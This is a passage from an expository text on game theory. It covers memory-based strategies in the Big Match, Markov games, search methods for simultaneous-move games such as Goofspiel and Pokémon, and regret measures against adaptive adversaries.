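3. He plays Right through round n and Left in every round after that.
4. If she stops by round n, she gets a permanent 0. If she never stops, she earns n points in the first n rounds and nothing afterward. She gets a permanent 1 only if she stops after round n, which has a probability below ε.
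5. Over T rounds, her average is therefore at most ε + n/T, which he can bring as close to 0 as he likes in a long game.

Suppose player 1 plays Top with probability 1% in every round. The chance that she still hasn't played Top after 459 rounds is just under 1%. If player 2 plays Right for 459 rounds and Left from then on, player 1's expected payoff is only about 0.01 per round in a game of 100,000 rounds.

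#### A player who sees neither actions nor payoffs

If player 1 never finds out what player 2 did, schedules are all she has. Her own past actions don't help, because they have all been Bottom for as long as play continues. Seeing her payoffs would be enough, since a payoff of 0 after Bottom means that he played Left and a payoff of 1 means that he played Right. If she sees neither, her guarantee is 0:

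| What the players see | Player 1's guarantee |
|---|---|
| Player 1 sees player 2's current action | 1 |
| Player 1 sees only past actions | 1/2 |
| Player 1 sees neither past actions nor payoffs | 0 |
| Player 2 sees player 1's current action | 0 |

In the third case, player 2 still has no single strategy that holds her below 1/2. Suppose she knows his strategy. If he will play Left with probability above 1/2 in some round, she can play Bottom until the first such round and then Top. Otherwise, she can play Bottom forever. Either way, she averages at least 1/2. The most she can guarantee is 0, while the least he can hold her to is 1/2, so the game has no value. The minimax theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only finite games.

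#### An opponent who cannot change

The schedule fails because player 2 can change his behavior once the danger has passed. Grand-Clément and Vieille studied the case where he must choose one mixed action and keep it, which models planning in an unknown but fixed environment. Player 1 can then play Top with probability 1/2 in the first round and Bottom forever after. If he plays Left with probability y, she averages y if she stops and 1 − y if she doesn't, so her overall average is 1/2.

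Grand-Clément and Vieille also looked at a variant in which player 2 has a third action, which always pays 1/2 and lets play continue even if player 1 plays Top. No schedule for player 1 comes close to guaranteeing 1/2, even against an opponent with a fixed mixture. But she can guarantee 1/2 against such an opponent by tossing a coin before each round, playing Top as long as it lands heads, and playing Bottom forever after the first tails. She has to remember whether she has tossed tails, but nothing about player 2. In another of their games, they found that she does need to observe player 2's actions, even though his mixture never changes.

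### Blackwell and Ferguson's rule

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that not every strategy in the Big Match is worthless, even though schedules are. Hansen and colleagues point out that the usual advice about sunk costs could lead someone to conclude otherwise. That advice is to ignore the past when it doesn't affect what lies ahead, and while play continues, the rest of the Big Match looks the same whatever has happened so far.

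In one of their solutions, player 1 keeps a count, m, of how many more times player 2 has played Right than Left. She also chooses a whole number M before the game starts. In each round, she plays Top with probability

1/(m + M + 1)²

*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) explains how player 1 uses player 2's past actions to decide whether to stop. If he has mostly played Right, she has been earning well and has little reason to risk stopping. If he has mostly played Left, she has earned little, but he has been taking a large risk and she becomes more likely to stop.

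Here is how a game might start with M = 9:

| Round | Count before the round | Probability of Top | Player 2 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/100 = 1.0% | Left |
| 2 | −1 | 1/81 = 1.2% | Left |
| 3 | −2 | 1/64 = 1.6% | Right |
| 4 | −1 | 1/81 = 1.2% | Left |
| 5 | −2 | 1/64 = 1.6% | Left |
| 6 | −3 | 1/49 = 2.0% | |

If the count ever reaches −9, the probability of Top is 1 and she stops for certain.

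The plan that beat the schedule no longer works. Suppose again that player 2 plays Right for 459 rounds and then switches to Left. During the first 459 rounds, her probability of Top falls so quickly that she has a 90% chance of not stopping in any of them. Even if he played Right forever, she would have only a 10% chance of ever stopping. After he switches, every Left makes her more likely to stop, and she is certain to stop within 469 rounds. She then gets a permanent 1. Over 100,000 rounds, she averages about 0.90, compared with 0.01 for the schedule.

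With the record, player 1 can make player 2's future risk depend on his past actions, so he can't wait until it is safe to play Left. She still can't predict from it what he will do next.

#### How much the rule guarantees

Over T rounds, player 1's average payoff is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T)

whatever player 2 does. A larger M gives a better guarantee in the long run but takes longer to pay off:

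| Rounds | Guarantee with M = 9 | Guarantee with M = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.405 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.490 |
| 100,000 | 0.450 | 0.495 |

Renault's proof has two parts. The first replaces player 1's actual payoffs with a credit of 1/2 for each round before she stops and her permanent payoff for every round from then on. While play continues, player 2's Lefts can never outnumber his Rights by more than M, so after playing Bottom s times she has earned at least (s − M)/2 points, compared with s/2 in credits. The credits therefore exceed her actual payoffs by at most M/2 points in total, or M/(2T) per round over T rounds.

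The second part shows that her average credit in any given round is at least M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.45 when M is 9. We only need to check this when player 2 follows a fixed list of Lefts and Rights. He has nothing to react to, because he sees her play only Bottom while the game continues, and if he randomizes, the result is an average over such lists.

The proof is by induction on the round number. In round 1, with M = 9, she plays Top with probability 0.01. The worst case is that he plays Right, which gives her an average credit of 0.99 × 1/2 = 0.495, above 0.45.

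Now suppose that the claim is true for round t, for every value of M. To prove it for round t + 1, look at what he does in round 1. A Left lowers the count by 1, which has the same effect on all her later choices as lowering M by 1. If play continues, it is as if she were starting again with M = 8, and round t + 1 is round t of this new game. A Right has the same effect as raising M to 10. The claim for round t guarantees an average credit of 8/18 in the first case and 10/22 in the second. Including the 1% chance that she stops in round 1, her average credit in round t + 1 is at least:

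- after a Left: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 8/18 = 0.45
- after a Right: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 10/22 = 0.45

Both calculations give M/(2(M + 1)) whenever M is at least 1. (If M is 0, the claim is only that her average credit isn't negative.) The claim therefore carries over from each round to the next. The square in the rule makes the two results equal, so player 2 cannot gain by choosing one action over the other.

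In *The Bad Match*, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987) used the same rule in a related game. The payoff from each round of continued play cancels out in the next round, so the long-run average is always 0 and the players care about the running total instead. Strategies that ignore the opponent's past actions again guarantee only the worst result.

### Which other games need a memory

The Big Match is a simple *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. In such a game, both players' actions affect the payoffs and the next state. The Big Match has three states: play continues, player 1's payoff is fixed at 1, or her payoff is fixed at 0.

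Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in the early 1980s that every zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a value, even if the players don't know how long it will last. For any margin ε, each player has a single strategy that comes within ε of this value in every game that is long enough.

Their strategy generalizes the idea behind Blackwell and Ferguson's rule. In every round, the player acts as if the game had a particular chance λ of ending, and plays the best strategy for that λ. After good payoffs, it tends to lower λ and plays more patiently. After bad ones, it tends to raise λ and gives more weight to immediate payoffs. In the Big Match, a lower λ means a lower probability of Top, just as a higher count does. The player needs to observe only the state and its own payoffs, but it has to know the rules of the game. (A later section covers players who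 have to learn them.)

Players can play some Markov games optimally without memory. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) cites two results from the 1960s. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp showed that players can do as well as possible using only the current state if the game is irreducible, which roughly means that play can always return to every state. Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman showed the same for games with perfect information. The Big Match is neither kind of game, because player 1 makes an irreversible choice without seeing player 2's current action.

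### How little memory is enough

Blackwell and Ferguson's count can keep growing as long as play continues, so player 1 needs more and more memory to store it. A natural way to save memory is to limit her to a fixed number of memory states. For example, she might remember only whether player 2 has recently played Left "often" or "rarely".

Hansen and colleagues describe two cases in which this memory is worthless. In the first, Player 1 doesn't also know the round number. In the second, she updates her memory by a rule without randomness, so Player 2 can work out its state from the actions both players have seen, as an opponent could with the pair-counting predictor in rock-paper-scissors.

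For a long time, nobody knew whether a fixed number of memory states could be enough for player 1 if she knew the round number and updated her memory at random. Hansen and colleagues proved that two states are enough. Their strategy divides the game into blocks of rounds and tests in each block whether player 2 is playing Left too often. If he keeps doing so for a significant share of the game, she eventually plays Top.

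That strategy works only if player 2 cannot see her memory. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, proved that if he can see it, no fixed number of memory states guarantees her anything. He can use the wait-and-switch plan on one memory state at a time. He starts by playing Right in every state and waits until she is very unlikely to stop in one of the states she often visits. He then switches to Left in that state, waits again, and moves on to another.

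She can still do well with a visible memory if the number of memory states can grow slowly. In every zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions, a number of memory states proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds is enough. She keeps an approximate count and changes it only occasionally. To add 1 to a count of 1,000, for example, she could raise it to 1,100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise leave it alone, which adds 1 on average. Getting from 1,000 to a million takes only about 73 steps of 10%.

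These are the results for the Big Match:

| What player 1 uses | Her guarantee |
|---|---|
| Round number only | 0 |
| Fixed number of memory states, no round number | 0 |
| Round number and a fixed number of states, updated without randomness | 0 |
| Round number and two secret states, updated at random | 1/2 |
| Round number and a fixed number of states that player 2 can see | 0 |
| Slowly growing number of states that player 2 can see, updated at random | 1/2 |

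Hansen and colleagues point out that whether the memory has to be secret matters for long-running computer systems that keep backups. If a strategy depends on secrecy, an opponent who can read any one backup can exploit it. If it doesn't, backups make the system safer, because an opponent has to corrupt more than one copy to disrupt it.

The same researchers have proved that a fixed number of secret memory states is enough in every zero-sum Markov game that, like the Big Match, has only one state that play can leave. It's still unknown whether this is true of all zero-sum Markov games.

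### When some rounds count more than others

Blackwell and Ferguson's rule protects player 1's average over the whole game but not over every part of it. Suppose M is 9 and player 2 has played Right 1,000 more times than Left. Player 1 then plays Top with a probability of about one in a million. If player 2 plays Left for the next 100 rounds, there is only about a 0.01% chance that she plays Top in any of them. If only those rounds counted, she would get almost nothing.

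Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match Under Translation-Invariant Charges*, proved that no strategy can avoid this problem entirely. He considered ways of averaging the payoffs of an infinite game that give the same result when every payoff shifts one round later or earlier. The ordinary long-run average is one example. Another gives all the weight to longer and longer stretches of rounds that are increasingly far apart. In Neyman's construction, stretches of 1, 2, 3, up to 100 rounds, totaling 5,050 rounds, come shortly after round 100 million. Such stretches make up a vanishing share of the game as it goes on.

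With this second kind of average, player 1 can guarantee only 0, even if she knows how the average works before she chooses her strategy. Whatever strategy she picks, player 2 can follow a list of actions in which he plays Left throughout the stretches that count, but she has very little chance of ever stopping on a Left. He still has no single strategy that holds her below 1/2, so the game has no value.

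If the ordinary average gets a share α of the weight and the special stretches get the rest, her guarantee is α/(1 + α), which is 1/3 with an even split. Neyman also showed that this problem does not arise for a decision maker with no opponent. If there are finitely many states and actions, a strategy that is best for every sufficiently patient decision maker is also best under all these averages.

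### Seeing past actions after a delay

So far, player 1 has seen each of player 2's actions before the next round. *Stochastic games with information lag* (Levy, 2012) studies players who see past actions only after a delay that can grow during the game. A player can still guarantee as much as it could without a delay if the delay grows slowly enough, but player 1 in the Big Match cannot if it grows too quickly. A longer delay gives player 2 more time to play Left before player 1 can respond.

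*The Determinacy of Infinite Games with Eventual Perfect Monitoring* (Shmaya, 2018) proves that certain infinite games have a value even when players see actions only after a delay. In these games, one of two players wins and the other loses, and there are finitely many actions to choose from at each turn. The theorem requires that both players eventually see every action and never forget what they have seen. It also requires a technical condition on the rule for who wins, which all ordinary rules satisfy. The delay can be very long and can depend on how the game has gone, and players can learn about an action bit by bit.

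Shmaya first shows that for every action, there is some fixed later round by which the opponent is certain to have seen it. He then defines a different game in which players announce their mixed actions openly, but chance doesn't draw the actual action until that later round. Nothing that has already happened is hidden in this game, and it has a value by an earlier theorem of Donald Martin. The hardest part is showing that the original game has the same value, even though players in the new game reveal their probabilities. As with the coin toss in matching pennies, announcing the probabilities does no harm if the draw stays hidden.

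Shmaya shows why eventual observation matters with a game in which both players decide each round whether to stay or leave. Player 1 wins if she leaves after player 2, or if she leaves and he never does. She loses if she never leaves, or if he leaves after her.

- If both players see each other's actions after a delay, player 2 always wins, however long the delay is. He stays until he learns that she has left, and then leaves.
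- If neither ever sees what the other has done, the game has no value. Player 1 cannot guarantee any chance of winning, because a player 2 who knows her strategy can wait until she has almost certainly left if she is ever going to. But if she knows his strategy, she can do the same to him.
- If only player 1 sees the other's past actions, she can guarantee a 1/2 chance of winning. She leaves in the first round with probability 1/2, and otherwise stays until she sees that he has left. Player 2 has no strategy that keeps her chance of winning below 1, so this game has no value either.

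## Searching ahead when both players move at once

The Big Match can go on forever, but many games end after a limited number of rounds. A program given the rules of such a game can plan by working back from the end. Chess programs search for the best move in each position. When both players move at once, a position may have no single best move, so the program has to search for a good mixed action.

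Researchers often test such programs on the card game Goofspiel. In the standard game, each player has a hand of 13 numbered cards, and a third set of the same cards serves as prizes. In each round, the players see the next prize, secretly choose a card each, and reveal their cards together. The higher card wins the prize, which is worth its number in points. If the cards are equal, nobody gets the prize. Each card can be played only once, so both players can work out what the other still holds. The only thing hidden from a player is the card the other is choosing now.

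### Working back from the end

Take a game with three cards in each set, where the prizes come in the order 3, 2, 1 and both players know this. Suppose Ann plays her 3 in the first round and Ben plays his 1. Ann now has 3 points and holds 1 and 2, while Ben holds 2 and 3. After the next round, each will have only one card left, so this is their last real decision. The table shows Ann's points minus Ben's over the last two rounds:

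| | Ben plays 2 | Ben plays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Ann plays 2 | −1 | −3 |

If Ben can predict Ann's card, he wins all 3 points. Her best mixed action is to play the 1 with probability 2/3, which loses her an average of 7/3 points whatever Ben does. With the 3 points she already has, she finishes 2/3 of a point ahead on average. The program enters this number in the table for the first round and works out the other entries in the same way:

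| | Ben plays 1 | Ben plays 2 | Ben plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays 1 | 0 | −2 | −2/3 |
| Ann plays 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ann plays 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 0 |

Both players should start with their 3, so they don't need to mix in the first round. But to fill in this table, the program had to solve a later position that does require mixing.

With more cards, players have to mix more often. *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games* (Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) solves a five-card game with a known order of prizes. In the solution, players mix in the opening position, in 8 of the 25 possible positions in the second round, 66 of 400 in the third and 246 of 3,600 in the fourth.

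### What goes wrong if the players take turns

It is tempting to treat a simultaneous game as if one player moved first, because programs for turn-based games are fast and don't need to mix. A version of matching pennies with two rounds shows the danger. The matcher wins 1 if both coins show Tails and 0 if they differ. If both show Heads, the players go on to a second round, in which any match wins 1 and a mismatch wins 0. With v for the value of the second round, the first round is:

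| | Mismatcher plays Heads | Mismatcher plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays Heads | v | 0 |
| Matcher plays Tails | 0 | 1 |

With simultaneous moves, both players toss a fair coin in the second round, so v is 1/2. In the first round, the matcher should play Heads with probability 2/3. Its expected payoff is then 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 if the mismatcher plays Heads and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 if the mismatcher plays Tails, so the whole game is worth 1/3.

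The matcher would get 1 every time if it could see the other coin before choosing, and 0 if the mismatcher could see the matcher's coin instead. Neither value is close to 1/3, and a wrong value for a later round also leads to wrong choices in earlier ones. For example, a program that takes v to be 1 would toss a fair coin in the first round, which guarantees only 1/4.

The values of the two turn-based versions are still useful because the true value lies between them. In a zero-sum game, seeing the opponent's current action can't hurt a player, who could ignore it. In Ann's position above, she loses 3 points if Ben can see her card and 2 if she can see his, and the true value is a loss of 7/3.

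If the two bounds are equal, the program has the exact value without working out any mixtures. Bošanský and colleagues give this example, with payoffs for the row player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 3 | 4 |

The row player gets 3 no matter who moves first, so the simultaneous game is also worth 3. Bošanský and colleagues used this shortcut in seven-card Goofspiel with a known prize order, where only winning, tying or losing counted. Plain backward induction examined 32 million positions and took more than two and a half hours. With the bounds, it examined about 199,000 and took less than four minutes.

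### Simulating games instead of solving them

The 13-card game can end in more than 10²⁹ ways, far too many to examine. Monte Carlo tree search samples them instead. The program plays many simulated games from the current position, choosing for both players:

1. In each position it has stored, it uses the results of earlier simulations to choose an action for each player.
2. When it reaches a new position, it stores it and finishes the game quickly, usually with random moves.
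3. It uses the result to update its records for every stored position it passed through.

The most common rule for the first step is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It gives each action the score

average payoff + C√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and n is the number in which the player chose this action. The second term encourages the program to try neglected actions, and C controls how much. Each player's action is the one with the highest score.

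UCT works well in turn-based games, but it can fail badly when it chooses for both players at once. Bošanský and colleagues show this with a very simple game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 0 |

The row player should always play Top, and the column player, who wants the row player's payoff to be low, should always play Left. Suppose UCT tries Top against Left and then Bottom against Right. Both give 0, so each player's two actions have equal scores. If UCT breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, it alternates between these two pairs forever. It never tries Top against Right, which would show that Top is better.

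Neither simulated player sees the other's current action, but their actions are linked because both players choose by the same rule. UCT therefore compares the payoff of Top against Left with the payoff of Bottom against Right, instead of comparing Top and Bottom against the same opposing action.

In 2009, Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, in *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games*, found the same problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. These are the row player's points, out of 100:

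| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Paper | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| Scissors | 0 | 55 | 50 |

In equilibrium, the players choose Rock with probability 1/16, Paper with probability 10/16 and Scissors with probability 5/16, and each averages 50. In one run of UCT, the two players' records became identical, so from then on they always chose the same action and tied. Each action seemed to be worth 50, the equilibrium value, and UCT kept cycling through all three equally often. An opponent who always played Rock against that mixture would average 58.3.

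UCT gets much closer to equilibrium when it breaks ties at random. Bošanský and colleagues ran 100 million simulations of an equivalent game and measured the error as the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses. With fixed tie-breaking, the error was between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on C. When UCT chose at random between actions with nearly equal scores, the error was between 0.01 and 0.05, though UCT still did not reach the exact equilibrium.

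### Selection rules based on regret

Other selection rules draw from a mixed action in every simulation. One of them, regret matching, tracks each action's regret, roughly how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action (the next section covers regret). It then chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, leaving out any with negative regret.

Suppose a player in ordinary rock-paper-scissors starts with Rock and loses 1 point to Paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. In the next round, the player chooses Paper with probability 1/3 and Scissors with probability 2/3. These probabilities keep changing as the regrets build up, so the program uses their average over all the simulations.

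In a single zero-sum table with value v, the averages approach equilibrium for the following reason. Suppose each player's average regret has fallen to ε or less:

1. Some fixed action would have earned player 1 an average of at least v against what player 2 actually did. Player 1 has therefore averaged at least v − ε.
2. By the same reasoning for player 2, player 1 has averaged at most v + ε.
3. No fixed action could then have earned player 1 more than v + 2ε. Player 2's average mixture is therefore within 2ε of the best possible, and so is player 1's.

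A game with several rounds is harder, because the payoffs in early positions come from later positions where the program is still learning. Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, proved that the search still gets close to an equilibrium under three conditions:

- In a single table, the selection rule eventually brings average regret down to ε or less against any opponent.
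- The program never stops trying any pair of actions.
- Each position passes back the average of all its results so far, not just the latest one.

The players' average mixtures then form an approximate equilibrium from every position onward. The guaranteed error is about 2D²ε in a game of D rounds, or about 50ε in a game of five, because errors in later rounds distort the payoffs in earlier ones.

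Most programs pass back only the latest result. Kovařík and Lisý (2018) proved in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that low regret is not enough to ensure that these programs approach equilibrium. They constructed a selection rule that has no regret in the long run but leads the search to a result far from equilibrium. This can happen if a later position's results are correlated with the choices that lead to it, which gives the program an unrepresentative sample. In their experiments, regret matching and another common rule, Exp3, did not have this problem, and passing back the latest result was faster than averaging.

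The random moves that keep the program exploring also limit its accuracy. According to Bošanský and colleagues, a program that explores with a fixed probability γ can't get closer to equilibrium than γD in some games.

### Results in Goofspiel

Bošanský and colleagues compared these methods in Goofspiel with five cards and a known order of prizes, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Exact methods that used the turn-based bounds solved the game in less than a second. UCT still had an error of more than 0.35 after 500 seconds, but regret matching and Exp3 came much closer to equilibrium.

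The researchers then had the programs play the 13-card game with a random order of prizes and one second to think per move. The table shows how often regret matching and UCT won, counting a tie as half a win:

| Opponent | Regret matching | UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction that looks only a few rounds ahead | 74.1% | 64.0% |
| Exp3 | 58.9% | 55.6% |
| Online outcome sampling | 52.5% | 48.8% |
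| Random play | 85.2% | 77.3% |

Regret matching and UCT were practically even when they played each other, with regret matching winning 50.3%. The weakness UCT showed in the small game hardly mattered here, probably because none of its opponents targeted it.

Online outcome sampling, another regret-based method, provably converges, and it approached equilibrium faster than any other sampling method in the five-card game. In the 13-card game, it had time for only about 13,000 simulations in the opening position, and its regret estimates there had roughly 50 to 120 times the variance of those from regret matching.

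UCT did better in games where few positions require mixing. In Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game, it beat regret matching 70% of the time. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Variants for Simultaneous Move Games* also found that, across nine games, the best method depends strongly on the game and the opponent.

### Pokémon battles

Competitive Pokémon is a much larger game with the same basic problem. In its official format, each player has two Pokémon on the field and two in reserve. Every turn, both players choose a move or a switch for each Pokémon on the field, without seeing the other's choices. The move Protect blocks attacks on the Pokémon that uses it but is wasted if the opponent attacks its partner. Players therefore benefit from predicting the opponent's choices and from being hard to predict themselves.

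*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a program that solves a table of payoffs on every turn. Each side can have hundreds of actions, so a neural network first picks out the most promising ones. A simulator then works out the possible results of each pair of actions, and the network estimates how good the resulting positions are. The program looks further ahead where that seems most useful. It finds a mixture of actions for each player with counterfactual regret minimization, a method developed for poker.

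In games against people, PokaiTrainer picks its action at random but gives the more likely actions more weight than the calculated mixture does. It won 89 of 150 best-of-three matches on a public website, where its rating mostly stayed between 1350 and 1400 and its opponents' ratings averaged about 1320. On more than a third of the turns Yu could check, the opponent chose a pair of moves the program had not considered, but considering more pairs did not make the program stronger.

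PokaiTrainer estimates what players can't see about the opponent's team, which is exactly how the opponent has divided up its Pokémon's stats, such as speed and strength, and which two Pokémon are in reserve. The program starts with probabilities for these and updates them after each turn. For example, if a Pokémon moves earlier than expected, it is probably one of the faster versions. But the program doesn't learn the opponent's habits, such as using Protect too often, and assumes that the opponent will play well.

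Yu also replaced the regret-based method with UCT, keeping the same network, search tree and lists of actions but running ten times as many iterations. The UCT version won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the original, so the two were about evenly matched. Yu then tested both against an opponent that knew the program's action probabilities on each turn and chose its best response to them. This opponent won 83.6% of games against the UCT version but only 49.6% against the original, a difference that the games between the two versions had not revealed.

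Another Pokémon program, described in *PokéChamp* (2025), uses a language model to suggest actions for both sides. According to Yu, it then picks the action for which the opponent's best reply does the least harm, as if the opponent could see its choice before replying. The program in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) doesn't search ahead. It chooses actions with a neural network trained on human battles and on games against itself.

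### Playing safe or exploiting the opponent

The main appeal of equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games is that it is safe. Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes each side of the game equally often can't lose on average to anyone, even without knowing anything about the opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, this safety means giving up any profit. Equilibrium play can profit in games like Goofspiel, where some choices are mistakes. In the three-card game above, an opponent that starts with the 2 against Ann's 3 falls 2 points behind on average, even though Ann doesn't try to predict its move.

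Shafiei and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and exploiting an opponent in five-card Goofspiel, using a program that had a model of how UCT plays. The program assumed that its opponent would follow the model with probability p and otherwise play as well as possible, and it looked for the best strategy under that assumption. A win was worth 100 points and a draw 50:

| p | Average against UCT | Average against a best response to the program |
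|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 52.4 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 49 |
| 0 | 50.6 | 53 |

When the program relied entirely on the model, it won most of its games against UCT but lost almost every game against an opponent who knew its strategy. It was safe but gained almost nothing when it did not use the model. The results are noisy. The last row suggests that the best response scored below 50, which a true best response could not do because the game is symmetric.

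A simpler approach is to choose at random, before each game, between the fully trusting strategy and the safe one. Choosing the trusting strategy 57% of the time would also average 70 against UCT, but would average at least 23 against a best response, compared with 10 in the table. Shafiei and colleagues concluded that this kind of mixing works better in Goofspiel, although earlier research on poker had found the opposite. If the calculations were exact, however, the strategy for p = 0.75 would score at least as well as any mixture when the average against UCT counts for 75% and the average against a best response counts for 25%. In the table, it scores 55 by that measure, while the fully trusting strategy scores 63.5. The program had only 20 seconds per move, so it may not have found the best strategies.

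Even a program that knows its opponent uses UCT can have the wrong model of that opponent. In the uneven version of rock-paper-scissors, Shafiei and colleagues found that UCT no longer chose each action a third of the time when the two simulated players had different values of C. With C at 100 for the first player and 50 for the second, the first player chose Scissors 81% of the time.

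## A learner facing an adversary that remembers

A program that relies on a model of its opponent can lose badly if the model is wrong. A player without a reliable model can pursue the more modest goal of earning almost as much as the best single action would have earned over the whole game.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock for the first half of the rounds and Paper for the second half. The equilibrium strategy averages 0. Always playing Paper wins every round in the first half and ties every round in the second, for an average of 1/2. Always playing Scissors averages 0, and always playing Rock averages −1/2.

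*External regret* is the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned and what the player actually earned, keeping the opponent's actions the same. If aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions in round t, and u is the player's payoff, the external regret after T rounds is

max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

In the example, the equilibrium player's regret is T/2 on average. A learner does well by this measure if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its regret per round then shrinks toward zero.

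Multiplicative weights is one rule that achieves this. The learner keeps a weight for each action and plays actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it works out what every action would have earned and increases the weights of the better ones relative to the others. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, give the standard guarantee for a game of known length T. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, expected regret is at most √((T/2) ln n). Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors range from −1 to 1, so the limit doubles, to about 148 points in 10,000 rounds. Against the opponent above, the learner therefore averages at least 0.485 points per round.

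The learner could still do much better. In the second half, Scissors would win every round, but the learner almost always plays Paper because Paper's early lead over Scissors never disappears. Switching from Paper to Scissors at the right moment would average 1 per round, but external regret compares the learner only with fixed actions.

### What the adversary can see

Learning theorists call the opponent an *adversary* when they want a guarantee that holds whatever it does. They usually assume that it knows the learner's rule. How much regret it can cause then depends on what else it can see before choosing:

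| What the adversary sees | Growth of the best guarantee on external regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing the learner does | √T |
| The learner's past actions | √T |
| The learner's past actions and current mixed action | √T |
| The learner's current action | T |

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls an adversary *oblivious* if its choices do not depend on the learner's actions, and *adaptive* if they do.

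An adversary that sees the current action defeats every learner. In rock-paper-scissors, it can always play the winning reply, so the learner loses all T rounds and its total is −T. Suppose the adversary plays Rock r times, Paper p times and Scissors s times. Against those actions, always playing Rock would earn s − p, always playing Paper r − s, and always playing Scissors p − r. These totals add up to zero, so at least one is not negative, and the learner's regret is at least T.

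A learner that doesn't randomize has the same problem as the pair-counting predictor against an adversary that knows its rule. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result.

Letting the adversary see the current mixed action does much less damage. An adversary that knows the learner uses multiplicative weights can already calculate the current probabilities from its own past choices. Seeing the learner's past draws doesn't help it either, because the weights depend only on the adversary's actions. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) proves for a related family of rules that a guarantee against oblivious adversaries also holds against adaptive ones.

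Harvey and colleagues point out one small exception. An adversary that can decide when the game ends can watch the learner's draws and stop after an unlucky run. This can raise the regret above √T by a factor that grows extremely slowly, like √(log log T).

### An opponent that responds

These guarantees hold against adaptive adversaries, but external regret is a poor measure of how well a learner does against them. One example is playing against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0).

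If a learner cooperates for 100 rounds, so does tit-for-tat, and the learner earns 300 points. Always defecting against those 100 cooperative actions would earn 500, so the learner's external regret is 200. But tit-for-tat would have responded to defection by defecting from the second round on, so a learner who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or 104 in total. That learner's external regret is 0, because defecting was the best reply to everything tit-for-tat did.

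A learner with low external regret can't keep cooperating for long. Whichever action the opponent takes, defecting earns at least 1 point more than cooperating, so each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the learner's regret relative to always defecting. If that regret grows like √T over T rounds, the share of rounds the learner spends cooperating must shrink toward zero, and its average payoff against tit-for-tat falls toward 1.

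In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), Arora, Dekel and Tewari explain that the comparison is flawed because it assumes the adversary would respond to the learner's actual actions even if the learner had played something else. A learner can even reduce its external regret by making the alternatives look worse. If a certain action always leads the adversary to give every action the minimum payoff in the next round, a learner who keeps repeating that action will have low regret but terrible payoffs.

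They proposed *policy regret* instead, which lets the adversary respond to the fixed action as it would have done. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the payoff in round t, which can now depend on everything the learner has done so far. The two measures are:

- external regret: max over a of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)
- policy regret: max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

If the learner randomizes, both use its expected payoffs. Against an oblivious adversary, the two are equal. Against tit-for-tat, they rank the learners in opposite ways:

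| Learner's actions over 100 rounds | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Policy regret still compares the learner only with fixed actions. A learner who cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects earns 302, so its policy regret is −2. (*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the idea to games with a changing state.)

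### A mistake that cannot be undone

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no learner can keep its policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Their adversary punishes one possible first action forever:

1. The adversary knows the learner's rule, so it knows which action the learner is most likely to play first. Call this action y and its probability p. With k actions, p is at least 1/k.
2. The first round pays 0 whatever the learner does.
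3. In every later round, all actions pay 0 if the learner's first action was y, and all actions pay 1 if it wasn't.
4. The learner's expected total is (1 − p)(T − 1). Any fixed action other than y would have earned T − 1.
5. The learner's policy regret is therefore p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T.

With two actions and 1,001 rounds, the policy regret is at least 500. The external regret is 0, because all actions give the same payoff within any round. The record of past payoffs doesn't help, because the learner can't undo its first action.

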